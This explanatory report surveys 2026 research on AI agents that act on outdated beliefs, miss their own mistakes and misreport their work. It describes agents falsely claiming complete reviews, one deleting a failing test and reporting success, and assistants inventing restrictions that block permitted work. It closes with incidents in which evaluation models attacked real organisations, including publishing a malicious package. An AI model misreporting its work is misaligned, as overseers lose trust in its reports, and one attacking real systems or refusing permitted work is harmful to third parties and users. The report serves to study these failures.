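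Putting the instruction to read the documentation among the standing instructions made things worse. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task, but only 4% did in the final task, where nearly all the agents used the old form. Placing the instruction next to the request made every agent check the documentation, but this helps only if the documentation contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent still searched it, and success rose only from 23% to 25%. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

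Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much in both settings. With incomplete documentation, it raised success to 69%, but agents made 10.6 calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience. They still made the old mistake before repairing it. Repairing a mistake afterwards is acceptable for a calendar entry, which an agent can edit, but not for a payment to a stranger. An agent might make fewer calls by limiting its checks, as ERRAND does, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

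When the service automatically returned the stored record, the agent received an error signal whether or not it checked for one. This raised success to 79%, which supports the claim about error signals. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong state and made no further attempt to change it.

Agents also learned to check by copying examples. When Xu and colleagues gave agents an outdated history that included a checking step (a read-back), 84% of the agents copied it, and 88% of the tasks succeeded. When they removed the read-back, success fell to 58%. Researchers who study agents' memory often write the history themselves instead of letting the agent gain its own experience, so tests with carefully written histories may make agents look much better at coping with change than they are.

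### Keeping a belief after seeing evidence against it

Agents that never look at the result have no evidence against their old belief. Belief inertia is a different failure, in which an agent sees evidence against its belief and keeps the belief anyway. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using agents that carry out household tasks in a simulated world described in text. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to search for one.

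The researchers measured belief by adding a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then compared the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to the answers "yes" and "no":

β = [ℓ_yes(history) − ℓ_no(history)] − [ℓ_yes(no history) − ℓ_no(no history)]

Subtracting the second bracket removes any bias towards "yes" or "no" that comes from the question's wording. If a question scores 3 with the history and 1 without it, β is 2, and the history has pushed the model towards "yes". The researchers reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so that a positive value always meant a correct belief.

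They collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation, and measured the relevant belief three times in each. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, meaning the agent had no firm view. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it had a strong and incorrect belief. Seeing the result moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but it stayed on the wrong side of zero. The agents were therefore holding on to an expectation about what their own action would do, which they had formed just before the evidence arrived.

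When the researchers added a description of the true state of the world to the history, the agents corrected their beliefs and completed more of the tasks. This suggests that the agents could often have done the task if they had believed what they saw. But the description may also have helped by including useful facts beyond the one the agent had ignored. Because the researchers selected cases where agents ignored what they saw, the results don't show how often this happens.

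### Knowing that a memory is out of date

A contradiction is harder to notice when the new evidence doesn't mention the old belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, then mentions a broken leg months later. The second message doesn't mention commuting, but an assistant that plans the user's week should realise that the user can't cycle to work.

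The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which the researchers placed in long conversation histories full of unrelated material. Half involve a new fact about the same subject, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, like the broken leg, a change in one part of a person's life undermines a belief about another. For each scenario, the researchers asked three questions in separate conversations. The best of the language models they tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. It was right 55% of the time overall:

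| Question | Same subject | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Open: can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| Loaded: since the user rides every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |

The model did better when asked directly whether a belief was outdated than when it had to use the answer without prompting. The gap was larger for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 76% on direct questions about the same subject and 39% on open ones. In the warehouse, a robot with this problem would correctly tell a clerk who asked that the shelf had moved, but still head for aisle 2 with the next load.

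The low scores on loaded questions are harder to interpret. The question is the most recent statement about the user, so a model that writes the maintenance plan may be giving it more weight than an inference from an earlier message. That can be a mistake, but a somewhat different one from forgetting the broken leg.

Adding a separate memory program did not reliably help. One such program, LightMem, retrieved the newer message for 68% of the open questions, but the answer was still wrong in 79% of those cases, partly because LightMem had kept both versions. When a new message contradicted an old belief, LightMem's search often found that belief, but the program marked only 3% of those beliefs as needing an update.

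Whether larger models resist an outdated note better than smaller ones may depend on how plausible the note looks. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four versions of Qwen3 a stored note that a meeting was in Room A and a current calendar entry that put it in Room B. The models ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all small by present standards. The smallest followed the unaltered note 19% of the time, and the others essentially never did. When the researchers made the note look more plausible, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry, the order reversed. At the most misleading setting, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest 100%.

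The larger models were better at reading the dates, and this seems to have misled them. Preferring the more recent of two records is usually sensible, but it works only if the dates are right. An agent that uses dates to decide which belief is out of date therefore depends on another belief that could be false.

### When the change is easy to see

In *Experience Rot*, an outdated request produced a normal reply. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose outdated actions produced visibly different results in *ScrambleToolBench*. They gave 28 software tools meaningless names, so an agent had to learn what each one did by trying it. Between tasks, they swapped the names of seven tools without telling the agent. An agent that called a tool by its old name then got a different tool's output.

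Toh and colleagues counted stale calls, in which an agent used a name that no longer belonged to the tool it had learned. Qwen 3.6 27B made the most, at 3.7 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.4, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.9. The researchers treat these calls as a measure of belief inertia, but an agent that hasn't heard of any change has to try an old name at least once to learn that it no longer works. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls, but only because it gave up early, and it solved none of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of them despite having one of the higher counts.

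The stronger models therefore recovered from the change, but they needed many more actions to do so. Claude Sonnet 5 took 116 actions on average to complete five tasks when the names stayed the same and 194 when they changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 81 to 152, in the 90% of runs it completed. Both mostly searched through the tools again, although they could have used their own records to find the right one much sooner.

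The shortcut works because the names moved in a cycle. Suppose an agent knows that A reads files, B lists them and C tests the network. After a change, it calls A to read a file and gets a network test instead. According to its notes, C used to test the network, so it calls C and gets a list of files. B used to list files, so it calls B and reads the file, after two extra calls. With seven names in the cycle, the method takes at most six extra calls to find a tool. For an agent with complete and current notes, it should add about 4 actions per change on average, or 17 over the four changes in a run, while Claude Sonnet 5 used 78 more actions.

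That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Nobody had told them that the names moved in a cycle, and by the end of the first task they had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. Still, it shows another way that detecting a change may not be enough. These agents knew their map was wrong but did not use the parts that were still correct to repair the rest.

Giving agents a permanent record of what each tool did cut stale calls from 3.7 to 2.1 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised them from 2.4 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models still completed more runs with the record.

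### Conclusions that outlast the facts behind them

Correcting a belief does not correct what an agent has already concluded from it. Suppose the warehouse robot noted that it must deliver batteries before noon because they are in aisle 2, which cleaners close in the afternoon. A clerk then updates its map to show the battery shelf in aisle 5. The robot will go to the right place, but it may still refuse to deliver batteries in the afternoon.

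In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated conclusions in memory affect an AI assistant's accuracy. They gave the assistant 24 facts about imaginary companies and ports, six of them wrong, and let it save the conclusions it drew. A program later corrected each wrong fact. With the outdated conclusions still in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly. Removing them raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing them with unrelated statements of the same form and length raised it to 99.1%, so the harm came from what the conclusions stated, not from the extra text.

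The effect was larger on questions that required several lookups in a row, where the agent had saved an intermediate answer. In 38 cases, an update made that answer wrong. In these cases, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 92% when it saved nothing and 55% when it kept the outdated answer. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 97% and 76%. In 24 cases where the intermediate answer remained correct, keeping it did no harm.

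When a fact is corrected, deleting everything an agent based on it would usually be wasteful. In the first experiment, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, because the rest had enough support from other facts. An agent can find the wrong ones more easily if its memory records the grounds for each belief. A program supplied every correction at a fixed time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant could have discovered the original errors itself.

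A single false note can also limit an agent's abilities. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island. Each explored for 30 hours without an assigned task and kept notes in text files. The researchers then gave them specific tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks. One of the weakest builders had written in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this claim, the agent's towers were significantly taller across five new runs.

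Erasing a true note had the opposite effect. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra blocks, and without that note it built two towers in an hour instead of six. These tests are stronger evidence than a comparison between agents, since only the notes differed. The claim about stacking was false from the start, so it wasn't strictly an out-of-date belief, but an agent would probably treat a note that had become false the same way.

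### Obstacles that have gone or never existed

The note about stacking blocks shows why false beliefs about what is impossible can last so long. A robot that wrongly believes aisle 5 is closed never goes there, so it never finds out that the aisle is open. If it instead wrongly believed the shelf was in aisle 2, it would keep going there, and someone might eventually notice the missing batteries. On the island, another agent had recorded that it couldn't place the rock on the ground. It corrected the note only because it happened to try again, and then used the rock to help it climb to the highest point.

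Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, found many cases of this kind when they tested six AI systems as personal assistants. Unlike most of the experiments above, their tests included some of the strongest models of the time, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each assistant managed a simulated person's insurance, housing, work and similar affairs for 60 days. It had to find problems in the records and resolve them before their deadlines. The systems resolved between 24% and 62% of the problems in time.

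In 18.9% of the failures the researchers classified, the main cause was a restriction the assistant had imposed on itself. In one run, an office rejected a request for a rent review because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. The assistant, based on a Qwen model, guessed that another record was missing, though the office never asked for one. It saved an instruction to retry once the record appeared. Five days later, it reported that it wasn't retrying because the record hadn't arrived.

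A further 21.3% of failures happened mainly because the agent did not take or adjust an available action, and some of these involved obstacles that were real at first. An assistant based on Gemini noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available again, with a week left before the deadline. The assistant still had all the relevant facts in view, but it never tried again.

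Self-imposed restrictions were the main cause of 30% of classified failures for the Qwen system and 23% for Claude Fable, but only 2% for the GPT-6 system, which also had the highest success rate. The GPT-6 system ran in different software from the others, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

The researchers tested the effect of a false restriction directly by giving another model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly banned it from contacting the people involved in a problem. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with this note, and in 8 of 60 when they reworded the note without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, the model made the inquiry in all 60 trials.

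The inquiries also recovered when the researchers kept the false note but moved it from after the records to before them and stated that a temporary wait had ended. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. With the corrections, the model still followed real restrictions, and it never tried to contact anyone in 360 trials with a genuine ban on contact.

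## How often do AI agents miss their own mistakes?

In the experiments above, researchers changed a tool or planted a false note to see how agents would respond. To study mistakes that arise in ordinary work, Rahman and colleagues gathered records of 2,518 runs of agents working on long tasks. In 1,851 runs the agent typed commands into a terminal, in 565 it repaired real software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

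### After the first mistake

Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Just looking at files didn't count. Two annotators independently reviewed each run and agreed fairly well. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step was the first mistake.

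By this definition, the warehouse robot makes no mistake when it first drives to the end of aisle 2, because it has no evidence that the shelf has moved. It makes a mistake if its camera then detects the words "damaged goods" and it unloads anyway. The figures therefore cover errors that the agent had the evidence to avoid.

The annotators found a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. AI judges read the agent's later reasoning and found no acknowledgement that it had gone wrong in 38.5% of the runs. When the agent did notice, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When there was no visible sign of failure, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

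If 61.5% of agents noticed a mistake at some point and only 30.5% recovered, at least 31% noticed a mistake without recovering. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and detection as directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. The detection figure also depends on what agents wrote, so an agent that repaired a mistake without comment would count as having missed it.

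Mistakes tended to cluster. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, since a difficult part of a task could produce several in a row. But the AI judges also classified mistakes as either new or consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

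If the chance of a mistake depended only on whether the previous step was a mistake, a streak of mistakes would last 1.7 steps on average in software repair and 2.4 in terminal work. The damage can outlast the streak. For example, a robot can leave its batteries on the wrong rack and then drive back to its charger without a fault. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself.

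In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single step where things went wrong, and the recovery and detection rates don't cover those runs.

### What the surroundings catch

Agents overlooked their mistakes more often in software repair than in terminal work, but they also recovered more often. Among software repair runs that contained a mistake, the agent's reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76%, yet the agent solved the task in 72%. In terminal work, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% is low largely because most of the runs were terminal work. An equal mix would have given about 45%.

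Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When an agent breaks a piece of software, a failing test often exposes the fault, and a passing test later confirms the repair. The agent can fix the fault without recognising that its earlier reasoning was wrong. A terminal also prints error messages, but often nothing confirms whether the whole task is in order.

This explanation is plausible, and it supports the signal claim over the self-detection claim. But nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, so terminal tasks may just be harder, or their mistakes harder to undo. A programmer can restore the earlier version of an edited file but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

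*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of requests given in chains. They declared a request done once the tests they had chosen passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later.

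Gupta also changed the feedback so that, after a failed request, the agent learned from an outside check that its work was wrong and got one chance to repair it. This raised completion from 51% to 59%, and the mistakes that agents repaired no longer harmed later requests. The gain was modest, perhaps because the message didn't identify the fault. Identifying the fault had made a large difference to the desktop agents that Hu, Li and colleagues tested.

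### Predicting one's own success

An agent without a test to run might still find a mistake by rereading its work, but Gupta's agents were poor at this. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. Separate agents built on the same models estimated the probability of success at different stages. Before the work began, these agents saw the task and the existing code. Afterwards, they also saw the proposed change. They could read files but not run tests, so the experiment measured how well a model can judge work by inspection alone.

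The last two columns of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

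The forecasts were far too high, but that alone would be easy to correct. If an agent always forecasts 77% and succeeds 22% of the time, its manager can read "77%" as "22%". Worse, the ranking scores show that the models could hardly distinguish good work from bad, which no such correction can fix. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before they had seen the proposed change, although each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

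Doubts during the work weren't much more informative. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Stopping the agent whenever it lost confidence would have ended many runs that were going to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, reduced overconfidence. The share of failing changes that the reviewer gave at least a 70% chance of being correct dropped from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance because it matched the code around it. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad changes by about the same amount,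 so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for failing changes than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks this could also be chance.

The forecaster was a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of doing the work. Every combination of author and reviewer was overconfident, and Gemini rated GPT's changes more highly than its own, so a bias toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

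### Reports of success

In practice, people often learn how a task went from the agent's closing message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined how often such messages are false. In one set of tests, tau2-bench, agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure. Human readers agreed with the resulting labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In the second set, AppWorld, agents wrote "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels did not depend on wording:

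| Setting | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

These figures are shares of failed runs. Most customer-service runs succeeded, so about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations ended in a false success. The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and leaves out agents that stopped without writing anything. It also leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their messages couldn't show whether they had noticed a failure.

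In telecom, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, and false claims of success almost disappeared. Advani suggests that this check discouraged them, but telecom was the only such setting, so something else about its tasks could be responsible. More reasoning before answering didn't prevent the problem. Rates of false success in the customer-service tests ranged from 13% to 79% across models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of checking it.

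*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested newer models on a simpler kind of claim. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review 100 to 240 files of code, mathematical proofs or project documentation, write a short brief and report how they did the review. All the material fits in the models' working memory. A program then checks which files the agent opened. The check is lenient, because an agent counts as having opened a file if it saw a single line unique to that file.

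Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading. Usually it claimed a complete review, and otherwise it left the gap out. The table shows some of the twelve models:

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% |
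| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |

The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that something might be missing. The rates probably overstate how often this happens in everyday use. Simpler scenarios had failed to produce the behaviour reliably, so Smyth and colleagues designed these to demand thorough reading.

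Six of the models did another 1,200 runs. They had to use subagents, which are helper agents that do part of the reading, in half of the runs and were not allowed to in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

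### Not noticing or not reporting?

An agent may send a false report because it hasn't noticed that its work is wrong or unfinished, or because it has noticed but doesn't say so. A test or a read-back can help in the first case but adds little in the second. Many of the agents that reported success after silent tool changes had never looked at the result, so they had seen nothing that contradicted their report.

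Miscounting is unlikely to explain all the false claims of a complete review in OverclaimBench. An agent that did all the reading itself had a record of every file it had opened. If false claims came from losing count, they should be most common when an agent has missed only a file or two. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

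An agent might write that it has read everything because finished reviews usually contain such a sentence, without consulting its records or meaning to conceal what it knows. Smyth and colleagues describe something similar in the proof task. When they gave a model a single faulty proof to check, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it. It reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without any. The model had access to the whole error in these runs, but it appears to have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

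Subagents make it even harder to tell what information the main agent has. It may see only their summaries, and if one is exaggerated, the main agent can repeat a false claim that it has no reason to doubt. This could explain part of the rise in misleading reports when Smyth and colleagues required subagents.

In other cases the agent clearly did notice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and didn't mention the removal in the part of its report that Transluce published. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions. That is much lower than the OverclaimBench rates, but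 it counts only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the work went well.

Agents often admit a false report when someone challenges it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) collected such admissions from real conversations between developers and agents, and found that overstated success was the most common kind of false report. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes. Such an admission shows that the agent could find the discrepancy when it looked, but not that it had found it when it wrote the report. The agent may also just be agreeing with an annoyed user.

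A better test would be to ask an agent which files it had opened, without suggesting that anything was wrong. If the agent answered correctly but its report was false, that would rule out the explanation that it couldn't tell. Smyth and colleagues didn't ask such questions in their paper's runs, partly to make agents less likely to suspect a test. Even a correct answer wouldn't show whether the agent had thought about the matter before it was asked.

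Training could produce either kind of false report. If a grader sees only the final report, training may reward an agent more for claiming a complete review than for admitting a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them and could report completion out of habit without ever being wrong. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by giving an earlier model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

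The evidence suggests that agents often fail to notice their mistakes, and that failing to report the ones they do notice adds to the problem. Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters had no reason to hide anything, yet they still couldn't distinguish good work from bad. The agent that removed the failing test had noticed enough about its failure to report it accurately.

### Can another model find the mistake?

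If an agent misses its own mistakes, another model could look for them in the record of its work. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 of their labelled runs. The judges had to decide whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, name the step where the first one occurred. The best judge for each kind of work named the correct step in 27% of faulty software runs, 32% of faulty terminal runs and 63% of faulty science runs. None of the six is among the strongest models at the end of 2026.

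The judges seemed better at deciding whether anything had gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty runs that the judge catches. But a rule that raises the alarm for every run would also have scored well, because so many of the runs were faulty:

| Kind of work | Faulty runs | Best judge's F1 | F1 of a rule that flags every run |
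|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 51% | 70% | 68% |
| Terminal | 75% | 88% | 86% |
| Science | 37% | 80% | 54% |

The last column, which follows from the number of faulty runs, suggests that the judges added little in software and terminal work, and that terminal faults weren't really much easier to detect than software ones. The judges also made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty ones, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

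Advani's judges, mostly older models, also did poorly. On the customer-service runs, the best combination of judge and instructions ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one with probability 0.65, even though some judges had the full task specification. Confident language in the agent's messages made the judges more likely to believe it had finished. The best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because it comes from comparing false successes with failures the agent had admitted. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" for both groups and had no reason to rank one above the other.

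Naagarajan and Streif (2026) argue in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that many published scores in this field reflect patterns that anyone could exploit without reading the run. For example, failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In their customer-service data, ranking runs by number of steps placed a failure above a success with probability 0.72. Their best detector, which used the model's internal activity, scored 0.79, and 0.68 after they removed what transcript length could predict.

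A method can also find the labelled mistake from its position alone. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find the first database change that put the correct result out of reach. Only 66 runs had one. In the others, the agent had stopped too soon, and the usual convention is to label the point where it gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule was hardly better than chance. They propose subtracting the score of the best position-only rule from every result. If always naming the last step works 75% of the time, a method that finds the labelled step 80% of the time would get credit for 5 points. Several published systems keep a clear advantage after this correction, but the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested had none on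 runs where the agent gave up.

This criticism doesn't apply to the rates at which agents recover, send false reports or skip files, because none of those rates depends on a detector's score. It also doesn't improve the results for the judges and forecasters, whose scores were already low. Naagarajan and Streif found the same weakness in their own judge, which labeled 99% of runs as failures.

Some of the better scores may depend partly on the length of the runs. Advani trained simple programs on the words in a conversation or the sequence of an agent's actions, and they scored 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on AppWorld. Such programs may learn to use run length even if nobody intends it. In TRAVERSE, always naming the last step as the first mistake would do badly, since the first mistake in a faulty terminal run typically comes around step 7 of 24. But science runs are so short that a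 margin of three steps either way covers most of a typical run. The best judge came within three steps of the mistake in 84% of cases. Also, no correct software run in TRAVERSE has fewer than 20 steps, while faulty ones have as few as 6, so a model could identify some faulty runs by their length alone.

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, a small model called Scout with 4 billion parameters. It learned from 1,904 labelled runs, first by imitating written explanations of the labels and then by trial and error with a reward. The larger part of the reward was the share of correct steps that Scout approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it caught. On a faulty run, a judge that approves 90% of the correct steps and catches 60% of the wrong ones gets 0.54. A judge that approves everything gets zero, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. A smaller part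 of the reward depended on the verdict for the whole run.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and it could also choose among several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On 500 software tasks, the gain over a single attempt was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. On biological data, which was not in Scout's training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Comparing Scout with a rule that chooses attempts by length would show how much of these gains comes from analyzing their content.

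Choosing among finished attempts helps only if at least one of them succeeded, and it can't undo what an agent did during them. In one run that passed its final check, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

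## What happened when agents misread their situation in the real world?

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity tests. In six of them, a model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of information on the network of a fictional company. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have it, because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

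When the exercises began, the models correctly believed that everything within reach was simulated. That belief became false when a model reached the internet. The robot's map had also become false, but in that case the staff had moved the shelf, whereas here the agent itself had moved. Unlike the robot, the models also had a long stream of evidence about where they were.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had searched another 481 million transcripts without finding anything as severe. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work:

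| Model | What it took its real targets to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | In the run with the most aggressive actions, the target stopped responding. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out. |
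| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped. |

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The model went on to reach one firm's live database.

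### An honest mistake?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they reached was simulated. On this reading, they had the right goal but misunderstood their situation.

The example of the two robots at the start of this report suggests a way to test that. If an agent's only fault is a false belief, correcting the belief should change what it does. Anthropic ran many such tests for the September assessment. The researchers took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, edited the evidence, and let the model continue from there with simulated tools.

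The first check was whether Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence at all. Separate instances of the model each saw one tool output from the incident, without the rest of the record, and judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in 27%.

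The 79% and the 1% aren't quite comparable, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But when the original model did take a position, it was almost always wrong. The separate instances also hadn't read a prompt about a simulation. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to give up the idea, but enough evidence should still change its mind.

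When the security firms' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It relied on something like the idea that one very good simulator could fake every output, much as dirt on the robot's lens could spoil every reading.

The agent had come close to the truth much earlier, when it noted that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. It may have expected an earlier year because its training data ended before then. If so, an outdated belief about the date helped sustain its false belief that it wasn't on the real internet.

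The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, although the evidence had kept accumulating. The last of these acknowledgments disappeared at about the point where the software replaced the full record with a summary to save space. After a second summary, they returned in 30% to 40% of answers. An agent's view of its situation may therefore depend on what its summaries happen to retain.

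### Stronger evidence, same actions

In one set of replays, Anthropic made the signs of a real network harder to miss, for example by adding details of genuine security certificates. With these changes, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the new evidence. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

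The researchers then added a line to a tool's output to tell the model that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica. In replays with this line, the model never continued with its original method of publishing the package. In 22% of them, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

This somewhat supports the July reading, because an agent that didn't care whether its targets were real would have had no reason to stop. However, only an unambiguous statement had this effect, and agents rarely get one in the real world.

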